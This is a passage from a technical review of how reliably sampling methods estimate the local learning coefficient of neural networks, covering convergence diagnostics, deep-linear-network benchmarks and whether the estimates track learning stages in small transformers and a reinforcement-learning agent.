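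Allec and Ziatdinov (2025) report a more favorable result for weights in *Active and Transfer Learning with Partially Bayesian Neural Networks*. They train a small five-layer network on data about molecules or materials, then sample the weights of selected layers with a Gaussian prior centered on the trained values. This prior favors weights near those values, as the pull in the localized posterior does. Between 95% and 99% of the weights, depending on the dataset, had an R-hat between 1.0 and 1.1.

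Allec and Ziatdinov suggest using R-hat as an automatic quality check in laboratories where software chooses the experiments. If more than 10% of the weights had R-hat values outside the accepted range, the system would lengthen the warm-up or change the priors, and call a human if the problem persisted. A monitoring system for training runs could use the same check, but an R-hat threshold of 1.1 is loose, and the few weights that fail may be the ones that matter.

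The LLC estimate depends on the loss, which is a property of the network's outputs, so disagreement between the chains' weights is not reason alone to reject it. But good predictions are weak evidence that the estimate is accurate, because predictions can be accurate if the chains visit a representative set of functions, while the estimate depends on exactly how far the weights spread.

### Checks that can expose bias

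If halving the step size a changes the estimate by much more than the standard error, the original estimate was biased. In the averaging example with batches of 100, reducing a from 0.05 to 0.025 changes the long-run estimate from 3.16 to 1.79. The chain with the smaller step size needs twice as many steps to cover the same distance, so adding this check triples the total computation.

Repeating a run with half the step size and twice as many steps can miss poor exploration. For network A, this changes the estimate only from 56 to 55, because both runs are equally far from exploring the shallow directions. The check also misses any bias that remains when the steps become tiny, such as the bias preconditioned SGLD has because it leaves out its correction term.

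Estimates from an uncorrected sampler can be checked against those from a Metropolis-corrected one. A corrected sampler accepts or rejects each proposed setting of the weights with a probability that depends on how likely the proposal is under the target compared with the current setting. This removes the step-size bias, so a corrected chain that runs for long enough provides a reference value. Izmailov and coauthors used their HMC chains in this way to judge samplers that need less compute.

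But the correction takes too much computation for large networks. It requires knowing the change in nβL_n(w) to within about 1. In the example with a million training examples, evaluating both settings on the same batch of 1,000 still leaves an error of about 160, so every step needs the full dataset. Large networks also need smaller steps. Sommer and colleagues explain that the squared energy error, which measures how inaccurately the sampler simulates its path, grows in proportion to the number of weights, and that the acceptance rate falls exponentially as this error grows. In an idealized case with independent, identical directions, Fernandez-de-Retana and Almeida report that the HMC step size must shrink in proportion to the number of weights to the power −1/4. Going from 100 weights to a million would make the steps ten times smaller.

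**Stein discrepancies.** Gorham and Mackey introduced these in 2015 for samplers that, like SGLD, accept some bias in exchange for speed. Unlike R-hat, they use the gradient of the target, so they can measure disagreement with the target itself. They rest on an identity that holds for draws from the correct distribution but generally fails for others. For the localized posterior, one simple case of it is

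average of (w − w*) · [nβ∇L_n(w) + γ(w − w*)] = d

where d is the number of weights. It holds as long as the density falls off fast enough far from w*.

In the averaging example d is 1, but with batches of 100 and a = 0.05 the average is 6.3, so we can detect the bias without knowing the true LLC. The identity also reveals the bias of preconditioned SGLD. In the earlier example where that sampler returned 0.95 instead of 0.5, the average is 1.9. For the short run on network A, the average is about 120 when it should be 1,000.

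This check takes almost no extra compute. The expression is linear in the gradient, so the batch gradient that SGLD computes for its next step can replace the full gradient without biasing the average. In a chain that has settled, the average exceeds d by exactly ε/4 times the mean squared length of the bracketed term, computed with batch gradients.

A single average can be right by accident if the chain spreads too far in some directions and not far enough in others. This is less likely if the average is computed separately for each layer, where it should equal the layer's number of weights. The check also gives false alarms for flat directions. For network B, the average is about 217 instead of 1,000, although the LLC estimate is nearly right. Kernel Stein discrepancies test a family of such identities together, but they require computing an accurate gradient at every retained draw and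 comparing every pair of draws, and they tend to lose power in high dimensions.

**Simulation-based calibration** tests a sampler on artificial problems. One draws weights from the prior, generates a dataset from the network with those weights, and runs the sampler on that dataset. One then records where the original value of some quantity ranks among the sampled values. Over many repetitions, a correct sampler produces every rank equally often. If the sampler spreads too widely, too many of the original values rank near the middle.

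The argument holds only when β = 1, so LLC estimation needs an adjustment. Generating a dataset of nβ examples and using β = 1 gives the loss the same total weight as n examples at the original β. The method also needs hundreds of complete runs, so it is realistic only for small stand-in networks, and a sampler that passes on those may still fail on a larger one.

*NFDiag* (Nazli and Sellentin, October 2026) proposes a diagnostic that uses a normalizing flow, a neural network that learns a probability density from samples. The diagnostic examines many quantities jointly, whereas R-hat treats them one at a time.

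1. Train a flow on one chain, or on the first 70% of a single chain.
2. Use the flow to compute a probability density for every draw in both parts, and measure how much the two histograms of these densities differ.
3. Shuffle all the draws together, split them again at random and repeat the procedure. This gives the difference to expect when both parts come from the same distribution.
4. Divide the overlap from step 2 by the overlap from step 3.

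A result near 1 means that the parts agree, and Nazli and Sellentin suggest a cutoff of about 0.9. They applied the new diagnostic to a chain of 100,000 draws from a cosmology problem with 250 parameters. Every parameter had an R-hat below 1.01 and a bulk-ESS above 1,000, but the new diagnostic was about 0.7. After they extended the chain to a million draws and kept every tenth one, the diagnostic rose above 0.97.

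This is good evidence that checking parameters one at a time can miss problems in high dimensions. But the method compares draws only with other draws, so it can't detect a bias that all parts of the chains share. The tested chains all came from Metropolis-corrected samplers, which don't have SGLD's bias. A low score may also just reflect correlated or repeated draws, since the method measures how closely a chain resembles independent samples.

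An LLC run with a few hundred draws of a million weights is far outside the method's tested range. A researcher could apply the method to a small set of summaries, such as the losses on 50 kinds of text, but would still need many more draws than usual.

The table compares the checks.

| Check | Detects sampling bias? | Detects incomplete exploration? | Practical for large networks? |
|---|---|---|---|
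| R-hat of the loss | No | Sometimes | Yes |
| R-hat of random weight combinations | No | Yes, with false alarms | Yes |
| Halving the step size | Yes, if it shrinks with the steps | Rarely | Yes, at three times the computation |
| Metropolis-corrected reference | Yes | Only if the reference explores further | No |
| Simple Stein identity | Usually | Usually, with false alarms | Yes |
| Kernel Stein discrepancy | Yes, but weakly in high dimensions | Partly | Only for few draws |
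| Simulation-based calibration | Yes | Yes | Only on small stand-ins |
| Normalizing-flow diagnostic | No | Yes | Only for a few summaries |

### What researchers do in practice

Published work still relies mainly on looking at loss traces. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest recent description of this practice. The paper reports susceptibilities for two transformers, one with about 15 million weights that models patterns of occupied sites on a grid, and one with about 430,000 weights that predicts the motion of colliding particles. Both sets of measurements used RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD.

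To choose the sampler's settings, the researchers tried a range of values for the step size, nβ and γ at several checkpoints and inspected the traces. They rejected settings whose traces had large spikes, kept drifting or were strongly autocorrelated, and settings with chains that leveled off at different values. Once they found a combination that worked at all the selected checkpoints, they ran it at every checkpoint and inspected the traces again.

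This is a sensible procedure, and comparing the levels of different chains amounts to computing R-hat by eye. A person may also notice a spike or a slow drift that a single number would not show. But the rejection criteria all test for stability or agreement, so chains that share a bias can pass all of them.

Hitchcock and colleagues calculated error bars from the differences between chains, using 12 chains for the grid model and 16 for the particle model. These error bars also leave out any bias that the chains share. Each chain for the grid model ran for 10,240 steps, and they kept only the last 512.

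Even that long burn-in may have been too short for some directions. With the paper's settings, the usual RMSProp formula can enlarge a step by a factor of at most 1,000. If the paper's step size follows the convention used here, a direction restrained only by the pull would have reached at most 40% of its long-run variance by the end of the run. This may be harmless for exactly flat directions, since they don't affect the loss. But nearly flat directions would also approach their long-run variance slowly, and as with network A, a level loss trace would not rule out a large effect.

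Hitchcock and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically study how the results depend on the sampler's settings. They rely instead on the measurements having correctly predicted which training data would speed up learning and tracked when the particle model learned to handle collisions. This supports the qualitative conclusions, but susceptibilities can have the right signs and ordering even if their sizes are wrong. An auditor who needs the sizes could apply the simple Stein identity to the existing chains and repeat a few checkpoints at half the step size.

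## How close do the estimates come to known answers?

In deep linear networks, where a formula gives the true LLC, a well-tuned sampler gets the LLC right on average, even with 100 million weights. This is the best evidence that LLC estimation can work in large networks. But in the main benchmark, the researchers judged step sizes by comparing the estimates with the true values and started every chain at an exact minimum, neither of which is possible with an ordinary trained network.

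### Why linear networks have a known answer

A deep linear network multiplies its input by one matrix after another, with no nonlinearity in between:

y = W_M ⋯ W_2 W_1 x

Deep linear networks are of little practical use, because a single matrix could compute the same function. But many different settings of the separate matrices give the same product, which makes the model singular. Miki Aoyagi published a formula for its learning coefficient in 2024. Furman and Lau (2024) point out in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* that nobody had yet calculated the learning coefficient of any deep nonlinear network.

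We can work out a small case by hand. Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, and suppose the correct output is always zero. It has eight weights, in two 2×2 matrices. If the inputs are independent with mean zero and equal variance, the loss is proportional to the sum of the squared entries of W_2W_1. Any pair of matrices whose product is zero is a minimum, but the minima have different LLCs:

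- Suppose W_1 is the identity matrix and W_2 is zero. Near this point the product is zero only if all four entries of W_2 are zero. The loss is a bowl in those four directions and the other four are free, so the LLC is 4/2 = 2.
- Suppose W_1 keeps only the first coordinate and W_2 keeps only the second. Near this point, three entries of the product being zero forces the fourth to be zero too. Only three directions matter, so the LLC is 3/2.

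Aoyagi's formula gives 3/2, because it returns the smallest LLC among all the minima. A regular model with eight weights would have an LLC of 4.

For the general formula, let H_0, …, H_M be the layer sizes, r the rank of the product matrix, and Δ_i = H_i − r. The formula uses a group of ℓ + 1 of the narrowest layers. If S is the sum of their Δ's, then S must be at least ℓ times the largest Δ in the group and less than ℓ times the smallest Δ outside it. Let P be the sum of Δ_iΔ_j over all pairs in the group, and let b = S − ℓ(⌈S/ℓ⌉ − 1), where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Then

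λ = ½[r(H_0 + H_M) − r²] + b(ℓ − b)/(4ℓ) − (ℓ − 1)S²/(4ℓ) + ½P

In the small network, r = 0 and the group contains all three layers, so ℓ = 2, S = 6, P = 12 and b = 2. The formula gives 0 + 0 − 4.5 + 6 = 1.5, as expected.

The formula also shows that a network with more weights can have a lower LLC. If every layer has H units and the product of the matrices is zero, the LLC λ is about (M + 1)H²/(4M). Going from 2 matrices to 20 multiplies the number of weights by ten but lowers the LLC from 0.375H² to about 0.26H².

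### The first tests

In 2023, Lau and colleagues showed that their estimator recovered the true LLC in models with two weights, and that repeated runs agreed in models with about two million weights. Agreement between runs is weak evidence of accuracy, so it remained unclear whether the estimator measured the LLC in large networks. Furman and Lau then tested it on random deep linear networks of six sizes.

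The networks had a random number of layers, random widths and random weights, and each matrix had its rank reduced with probability one half. Every chain used γ = 1 and batches of 500, and only the last 10% of its steps counted. All networks of a given size shared one step size.

| Weights (approx.) | Matrices | Layer widths | Training examples | Step size ε | Steps | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
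| 1,000 | 2–5 | 5–50 | 100,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 99 |
| 10,000 | 2–10 | 5–100 | 100,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 2–10 | 50–500 | 1,000,000 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 50,000 | 100 |
| 1 million | 5–20 | 100–1,000 | 1,000,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 99 |
| 10 million | 2–20 | 500–2,000 | 1,000,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 93 |
| 100 million | 2–40 | 500–3,000 | 1,000,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 54 |

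The estimates followed the theoretical values at every size, whether the chain started from the true weights or from weights that SGD had found. The last column falls partly because computing power was limited and partly because some chains diverged.

However, the reference values can differ from the quantity being estimated. Furman and Lau note that the formula gives the smallest LLC of any minimum, while the sampler measures the LLC at one randomly chosen minimum. They expected the two to be close but did not know, and in some cases they are not. For two H × H matrices, the first with full rank and the second with half rank, the LLC is 0.5H² but the formula gives 0.469H², so a perfect estimate would look 7% too high. If the second matrix is zero, the gap grows to 33%. The early tests therefore show that the estimates have the right order of magnitude and the right trend, but not whether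 they are off by a few percent.

Furman and Lau also compared SGLD with the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, which uses full-data gradients and a Metropolis correction. They ran both samplers on a ReLU network with ten inputs, two hidden layers of twenty units and ten outputs, and varied the dataset from 100 to 100,000 examples. The two gave nearly identical estimates at every dataset size, and SGLD was much faster on the large datasets.

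This is useful because the network is nonlinear, but the test was easier than it looks. Furman and Lau generated the labels from the true network without adding errors, as they also did for their linear networks, and this removes most of the batch noise. With realistic label noise, 100,000 examples and Furman and Lau's batch size of 32, the batch-noise bias would be about 270 times the step-size bias, by the rule of thumb nβ/m. Both samplers also used the same step size, so slow exploration that made one estimate too low would probably have lowered the other too.

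Furman and Lau also tested whether the estimate stays the same when one layer of a ReLU network is scaled up and the next is scaled down, and it did over eight orders of magnitude. However, they had set each layer's step size by hand to match the scaling. Apart from the effect of the pull, this makes the sampler take equivalent steps in every version of the network, so the result was close to guaranteed.

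### The 2025 benchmark

Hitchcock and Hoogland turned the linear-network test into a benchmark for comparing samplers. It has four size classes of roughly 100,000, 1 million, 10 million and 100 million weights. For each class they generated 100 networks and ran one chain per network, with a million training examples, batches of 500, γ = 1 and β = 1/log n. Each chain ran for 50,000 steps, of which they kept the last 5,000. A set of 100 runs in the largest class took about 7 GPU-hours, or around four minutes per network.

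They tested five samplers:

- plain SGLD
- preconditioned SGLD, in the RMSProp version
- AdamSGLD, which also adapts the step size for each weight but replaces the newest gradient by a running average of recent ones
- SGHMC, which gives the weights momentum and friction
- SGNHT, which adds a rule that adjusts the friction during the run

For each sampler and step size, they measured the relative error, (λ̂ − λ)/λ, and the share of runs that ended in numerical failure. They also counted how often the estimates put two networks in the right order, across all pairs.

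The latest version of the benchmark fixes the problem with the reference values. Its main tests use parameters that Hitchcock and Hoogland call special, where every matrix loses rank in a matching way and the LLC provably equals the value from Aoyagi's formula. A separate test uses generic parameters, whose matrices lose rank independently. Their LLC can be higher, and computing it requires solving a series of integer optimization problems. This becomes infeasible for large networks, so Hitchcock and Hoogland could compare the two kinds of parameter only in small ones.

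Every sampler had some step size at which its average error was about zero, but even a poor sampler would. The estimate is too low at very small steps and too high at large ones, as in Cai's runs on the product loss, so the average error has to pass through zero somewhere in between. The width of the range of accurate step sizes and what happens at its edges are better evidence of a sampler's quality.

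On this measure, plain SGLD did badly in the large networks. At the step sizes where its average error was near zero, a significant fraction of its runs diverged, so the remaining estimates come only from networks where it did not diverge. Preconditioned SGLD and AdamSGLD were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, and their estimates varied less for a given average error. Their advantage was clear at 1 million and 10 million weights but less clear at 100,000. In the latest version, it narrows at 100 million.

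The two adaptive samplers fail differently when the steps are too large. With preconditioned SGLD, the loss trace develops large spikes and the estimate jumps orders of magnitude above the LLC's maximum possible value, which is half the number of weights. With AdamSGLD, the estimate worsens gradually and the trace shows no obvious sign of trouble. Hitchcock and Hoogland rightly count the abrupt failure as an advantage, because an analyst who doesn't know the true LLC would notice it.

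The small networks gave a different ranking.

| Sampler | Special parameters, small networks | Generic parameters, small networks |
|---|---|---|
| SGLD | Too low, with large scatter | Accurate |
| Preconditioned SGLD | Slightly too high | Consistently too high |
| AdamSGLD | Slightly too high | Consistently too high |
| SGHMC and SGNHT | Accurate | Accurate, with less scatter |

Hitchcock and Hoogland used the step size with the best average accuracy for each sampler, and they have no explanation for the consistent overestimates. Leaving out a correction term, as preconditioned SGLD does, would push its estimates upward. But the omission doesn't obviously explain AdamSGLD's overestimates, since the Adam-based sampler that Rensmeyer and Niggemann tested erred in the opposite direction. Whatever their cause, the overestimates weaken the case for preconditioned SGLD as the default. Nobody knows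 whether they persist in large networks at generic parameters, and there is no particular reason to expect ordinary training to end at special parameters.

### Does correct ranking show that comparisons are safe?

Preconditioned SGLD and AdamSGLD also ranked the larger networks better than the other samplers, and across a wider range of step sizes. They ranked well even at some step sizes that were too small to give accurate estimates. Chains can therefore put networks in the right order before their estimates reach the right level, which supports the common practice of comparing estimates instead of trusting their absolute values.

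But the networks in each class differ greatly, which makes them easy to order. In the latest version, all layers of a special network have the same width H, and the rank is at most H/2. Aoyagi's formula then gives an LLC between about 0.25H² and 0.47H². If widths vary between 500 and 3,000, as they did for the largest class in the first version, H² varies by a factor of 36. Ordering the networks by width alone, without any sampling, would then get more than 90% of pairs right.

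An overseer would usually want to compare two checkpoints of one network, whose LLCs might differ by a few percent. A sampler could order the benchmark's networks by LLC almost perfectly and still order two such checkpoints incorrectly. A harder test would fix the architecture and vary only the rank, or report ordering accuracy separately for pairs with similar LLCs.

### Finding the step size without the answer

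In the benchmark, the true LLC shows which step sizes are accurate. For an ordinary network, whose true LLC is unknown, one could increase the step size of preconditioned SGLD until it visibly fails, then reduce it slightly. This sets an upper limit on the step size, but steps that are too small cause no such visible failure. The chain produces a low estimate, perhaps with a trace that looks nearly level. Furman and Lau warn that even a long, slow upward slope in the trace can mean that the estimate is far too low.

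They recommend a different check, which doesn't require the true LLC. For about one step in twenty, they compute the probability that a Metropolis-adjusted sampler would have accepted the step, but take the step regardless. They aim for an average acceptance probability between 0.9 and 0.95. A lower average means the steps are too large.

This rule is stricter in large networks because the small errors in all directions add up. For a bowl-shaped loss that is the same in every direction, with exact gradients, an average acceptance of 0.9 corresponds to a step-size bias of roughly 3% with 1,000 directions and 0.3% with a million. So the rule looks reasonable for large networks, but it requires the loss on the full dataset, since batch losses are usually too noisy for computing an acceptance probability. A high average acceptance also doesn't show that the chain has explored enough, because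 a chain with tiny steps would have nearly all of them accepted.

One step size may also not suit every network in a set. Furman and Lau found that the average acceptance probability varied widely between linear networks of similar size, and was far lower for some than for the rest. The same could happen between checkpoints of one training run.

A fairer test of current practice would hide the true LLC from an analyst, let them choose the step size from traces and acceptance probabilities, and only then compute the error. The linear networks are well suited to this test, and each run would take only a few minutes.

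### What makes linear networks easier

Starting at the true weights also removes the errors caused by the slope of the loss, which pushed the early estimates for Cai's digit networks into the negative thousands. The runs that started from SGD-trained weights only partly address this objection, because those networks trained for 50,000 steps on noise-free data that they could fit exactly, so they probably ended close to a true minimum.

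The pull towards the starting weights also has little effect on the estimates in these tests. With nβ of about 72,400 and γ = 1, directions with curvature well above 0.000014 count almost fully. The benchmark draws its inputs uniformly between −10 and 10, so the directions that matter typically have curvature in the tens. Hitchcock and Hoogland also keep the weights well conditioned in the latest version, so that no matrix shrinks or stretches any direction it preserves by more than a factor of about 2.7. The test networks therefore have few of the very shallow directions that made the short run on network A return 56 instead of 275.

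Linear networks also have only some of the degeneracies found in other networks. Inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between two layers leaves the output unchanged, and the weights have more freedom when the product of the layers' matrices has low rank. ReLU networks have others. If a unit never activates on the data, its outgoing weights can take any value. If two units have identical incoming weights, only the sum of their outgoing weights affects the output. These degeneracies depend on the data and are often only approximate. For example, a unit that activates on one example in 100,000 leaves its outgoing weights almost free. Hitchcock and Hoogland acknowledge that linear networks may not represent all forms of degeneracy, and they call for a wider set of benchmarks.

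Preconditioned SGLD gave more consistent curves across step sizes than SGLD did on single attention heads of a small transformer. The true LLC of these heads is not known, so the comparison shows how stable the estimates are but not how accurate.

### A volume estimate without SGLD

A separate method could check the estimates where no formula exists. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) directly measure the volume around a trained network.

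1. Pick a random direction in weight space.
2. Move away from the trained weights in that direction until the network's output probabilities have changed by a set amount. They measure the change by the KL divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions, and usually stop at 0.01 nats.
3. Convert the distance into a volume, which involves raising it to the power d, the number of weights.
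4. Average over many directions.

The method weights the volume by the Gaussian distribution used to initialize the weights, so the result is the probability that a randomly initialized network would behave like the trained one. For a Pythia model with 31 million weights, the estimated probability is one in 10 to the power 360 million.

The average is correct in theory but very hard to estimate, because rare directions with enormous distances contribute nearly all of it. A typical set of samples misses them and gives a volume that is millions of orders of magnitude too small. To reduce this error, Scherlis and Belrose sample flat directions more often, using the squared-gradient averages that the Adam optimizer already keeps. This raised the estimates considerably, but they say it is still unclear how close the estimates are to the true volume.

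Scherlis and Belrose's results seem to conflict with published LLC estimates. When they varied the cutoff, the volume of the Pythia model changed roughly as the cutoff to the power d/2. A regular model has this exponent, but LLC estimates for real networks are well below d/2. They suggest that the difference comes from using the KL divergence instead of the training loss, or from the Gaussian weighting, which limits how much flat directions can contribute.

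The sampling method could produce the d/2 exponent by itself. Suppose the loss is exactly flat along half of a network's d directions and quadratic along the rest, so that the true exponent is d/4. A random direction in a high-dimensional space almost always has about half of its squared length in the quadratic directions. The loss along it therefore rises with the square of the distance, and the distance to the cutoff is proportional to the cutoff's square root. The volume estimate raises that distance to the power d, which gives an exponent of d/2 whatever the true exponent is. Only directions lying almost entirely in the flat part would reveal the difference, and the samples practically never include one. Sampling flat directions more often increases the estimated volume, but the exponent stays the same as long as the loss is quadratic along every sampled line. The result is therefore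 weak evidence against the lower LLC estimates.

Comparisons between networks matched expectations better. The estimated volume shrank during training, as it should if the network becomes more complex. Scherlis and Belrose also trained an image classifier with an extra penalty that made it do badly on a hidden set of images. By the end of training, it had a smaller volume than a normal classifier, even when they measured both on ordinary training images that the two handled equally well. Earlier in training, it had the larger volume. These results agree in direction with the idea that networks that generalize worse are more complex, but checking the LLC estimates would require running both methods on the same networks.

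The volume method is not yet accurate enough to serve as the reference. Scherlis and Belrose instead propose running SGLD at a series of temperatures to compute a volume, and treating the result as the ground truth for their own faster method.

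## Do changes in the estimate track what a network has learned?

In small networks, the LLC estimate usually changes when the network learns something new, and the pattern mostly repeats when researchers retrain the network. But the estimate also changes when nothing recognizable happens, and few studies have measured how often. A change in the estimate is therefore a reason to examine a network more closely, but it doesn't show that the network has learned any particular thing. This evidence is indirect, because nobody knows the true LLC of these networks.

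### Stages in two small transformers

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied a language model with about 3 million weights and a transformer with about 50,000 weights that learns linear regression from examples in its input. They estimated the LLC at many checkpoints, smoothed the curve and placed a stage boundary wherever it leveled off. They then searched each stage for changes in each network's behavior and internal structure.

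| Network | Training steps | Main change in this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0–900 | Predicts the next token from the current one alone |
| | 900–6,500 | Learns common short sequences and starts using token positions |
| | 6,500–8,500 | Forms attention heads that look at the previous token |
| | 8,500–17,000 | Forms induction heads, which find an earlier copy of the current token and predict what followed it |
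| | After 17,000 | None found |
| Regression model | 0–1,000 | Learns the best guess that ignores the examples |
| | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to use the examples |
| | 40,000–320,000 (two stages) | Gets worse on unusually large inputs |
| | After 320,000 | None found |

The two stages from 40,000 to 320,000 steps matter most for safety because the regression model got worse on large inputs while it kept improving on typical ones, so its training loss did not reveal the problem. The LLC estimate fell sharply over the same period. Many weights in the network's final normalization layer also went to zero, which made the output insensitive to many other weights. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the fall. Two standard curvature statistics, the sum of the curvatures and the largest curvature, missed three of this model's four stage boundaries, but two of the four were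 already clearly visible in the loss.

Each estimate for the language model came from 20 chains of 200 steps. For the regression model, each came from 10 chains of 5,000 steps, with the first 1,000 discarded. When the regression estimates were repeated with new sampler seeds, their standard deviation was only 4.2, averaged over training, although single chains differed much more.

Hoogland and colleagues also reset the sampler's random seed at every checkpoint, so the chains used the same batches and noise each time. This is sensible because part of the random error then cancels in comparisons between checkpoints, but it also makes the curve look smoother than the precision of the individual estimates justifies. With fresh seeds, the late part of the curve was visibly noisier, and the researchers draw no conclusions from the language model's late training.

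They trained each network five times. All five regression runs went through the same five stages. All five language runs went through the first four stages, and in three of them the last stage split further. Later runs by an overlapping team were less consistent. Some lacked the stage from 6,500 to 8,500 steps, the only one of the language model's first four stages in which the LLC estimate falls.

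The main weakness is that the search for matching changes came after the stage boundaries were known. With enough measures of behavior and structure, something will change in most stages. The boundaries also depend on checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, and how flat the curve must be to count as level.

### One attention head at a time

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, measured each of the same language model's 16 attention heads separately. They let the sampler change the weights of one head at a time and held all other weights fixed. Each estimate came from 4 chains of 200 draws with no burn-in, at nβ = 30 and γ = 200.

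Skipping the burn-in does little harm here. At the step size of 0.001, the pull toward the starting point alone removes 10% of a chain's displacement at every step, so in a bowl-shaped loss, including the initial climb would lower the estimate by less than 3%. But the strong pull also raises the curvature threshold γ/nβ to about 6.7, so directions with curvature well below that contribute little to the estimate.

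Wang and colleagues sorted the heads by function into previous-token heads, current-token heads, induction heads, and heads that memorize common token sequences. Heads of the same type had similar LLC curves over training, and clustering algorithms that used only the curves largely recovered the types. There were only eight curves per layer, and the researchers chose the number of clusters by eye. But clusters fitted to the original run also worked on three new training runs, with a few exceptions.

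The researchers' best evidence is a prediction they made from the estimate and then tested. The model's two induction heads had nearly the same estimate on general text, but when the researchers sampled with computer code as the data, one head's estimate was clearly higher. They predicted that this head had specialized in patterns common in code. They then switched off each head in turn and looked at which of the model's predictions worsened most. For the head with the higher estimate, these involved more punctuation and special characters, as expected. The check relied on reading selected examples, but the researchers had the estimate first, and it led them to something they had not known.

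By the end of training, two simpler measurements ranked the heads in much the same order as the LLC estimates did. One was the rise in loss when a head's output was replaced with its output on a different input, and the other was the sum of curvatures. This agreement supports the ranking, which is all that Wang and colleagues ask readers to trust, but it also suggests that one could often get the ranking without sampling.

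For the whole network, the sum of curvatures kept rising after the LLC estimate had mostly leveled off. This could happen even if the loss were an exact bowl, because in the bowl formula each direction adds at most ½ to the estimate however steep it is, while the steepest directions dominate the sum. The gap between the two curves is therefore not enough to conclude that the LLC estimate measures something beyond curvature.

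The bowl formula is only a rough guide for this network. Wang and colleagues put the largest curvature during training at about 5,000. In a true bowl, a chain with their settings would diverge along any direction with curvature above about 127. They obtained usable curves, so either the loss flattens quickly away from the trained weights or their curvature figure, computed from very few text samples, is too high.

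### A task with clearly defined behavior

Checking whether the estimate follows behavior is easier when the behavior can be written down completely. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards. It replaces the loss with regret, the gap between the network's average reward and the best achievable average.

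Their network steers a mouse towards cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. In the main setting, the cheese is in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and can be anywhere on the grid in the rest. The mouse and cheese can be placed in only 14,520 ways, so the researchers could compute the regret exactly and detect each phase of behavior automatically. They trained 25 networks and estimated the LLC with 5 chains of 6,000 steps.

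| Phase | Behavior | Mean LLC estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random | 28 | 6 |
| 2 | Heads for the corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| 3 | Goes straight to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

The standard deviations measure variation among the trained networks, not the error of a single estimate. The estimate rose quickly at each transition, as the free-energy formula predicts when a learner moves from a simple, poor solution to a complex, better one.

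Regret fell at the same moments, so the LLC estimate might add no information beyond regret. Elliott and colleagues tested this in the 23 runs that had all three phases and rejected a straight-line relationship between the two (p = 0.0001), though the relationship could still be curved. In a more convincing test, they repeated the estimates using only episodes with the cheese in the corner, where regret is zero in both phases 2 and 3. The estimate still often spiked or changed slope at the transition between those phases.

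An overseer would want something close to this to show that behavior has changed on inputs missing from the available data. But these estimates varied much more within and between runs, and nobody has worked out how often such spikes occur without a transition.

In every run of the study, the estimate drifted down during phase 3 although the mouse's behavior hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues think training was finding simpler ways to represent the same behavior. Another possible cause is that the weights kept growing while γ stayed constant. Their overall length rose within a range of 70 to 77. This growth could have lowered the estimate by up to about 17% if it left the network's function unchanged and the pull was strong.

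### Compression in larger models

Compression is the main outside check for language models of realistic size. A network with a low LLC has more room for its weights to change without raising the loss, so it should tolerate coarser rounding. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, using Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. They rounded the weights to evenly spaced levels and found the smallest number of levels that kept the rise in loss to 0.5 or less.

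Checkpoints with higher LLC estimates needed more levels. Over wide ranges of checkpoints, the relationship was almost linear, and straight-line fits accounted for at least 98% of the variation (R² ≥ 0.98). The fits excluded checkpoints outside those ranges.

The high R² is weaker evidence than it seems, because both quantities rise during training, and any measurement that grows steadily with training would have correlated well. Urdshals and colleagues also plotted the number of levels against the training step and got similar curves. A better test would compare separately trained models at the same step and check whether those with higher LLC estimates are harder to compress.

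The result also does not confirm the size of the effect in their theory. Their formula puts the bits needed per weight at roughly

(λ/d) × log₂(1/allowed rise in loss)

where d is the number of weights. Since λ is at most d/2, an allowed rise of 0.5 gives at most half a bit per weight, which is less than even the coarsest grid requires. At this tolerance, the terms that the formula leaves out must matter more than the one it keeps.

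Other ways of damaging the models gave weaker support. When the researchers replaced weight matrices with simpler approximations, models with higher estimates were mostly harder to compress, but this trend flattened late in the largest model's training. Adding random noise proportional to each weight produced the expected pattern, but the pattern was complicated when the noise had a constant size. Removing attention heads produced curves too ragged to compare with the LLC.

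The estimates came from 4 chains of 200 steps, or 100 steps for models with a billion weights or more. The step size was more than 300 times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest. The settings were the same across checkpoints of one model but differed between models of different sizes. Urdshals and colleagues call their result encouraging but warn that the estimates may be systematically biased.

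### What happens when there is no transition?

None of these studies shows how much the estimate moves in a comparable run without a transition. One researcher tried to measure this in a toy model of superposition, a tiny network that has to fit several features into two dimensions, and described the results in a 2026 forum post. In the standard case, the effective rank of the network's weight matrix, roughly the number of dimensions in use, stays near 1.81 for a while and then jumps to 2.

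Only about 25% of 20 training runs with identical settings showed this jump. When a clean jump occurred, the LLC estimate was higher at that point than at randomly chosen points of the same run. But the features had emerged much earlier, around step 700, while the measurable effect on the estimate came with the later jump. With less sparse features, the network kept two of them and had no transition, yet the estimate drifted about three times as much as in the standard setting.

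This small experiment by one author deserves limited weight. Five runs out of 20 are compatible with a true share anywhere from about 10% to 50%. The drifts are also hard to compare, because changing the sparsity changes the data. If sparsity is the chance that a feature is absent, each feature was present 70% of the time in the setting without a transition and 30% of the time in the standard one. That alone makes the loss surface at least 2.3 times steeper in the first setting. Under a strong pull the estimate is proportional to the steepness, so this could explain most of the threefold difference.

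The weaker conclusion, that the estimate can change a lot without a transition, probably holds. A network that learns to keep two features is still learning, so there was no reason to expect the estimate to stay constant.

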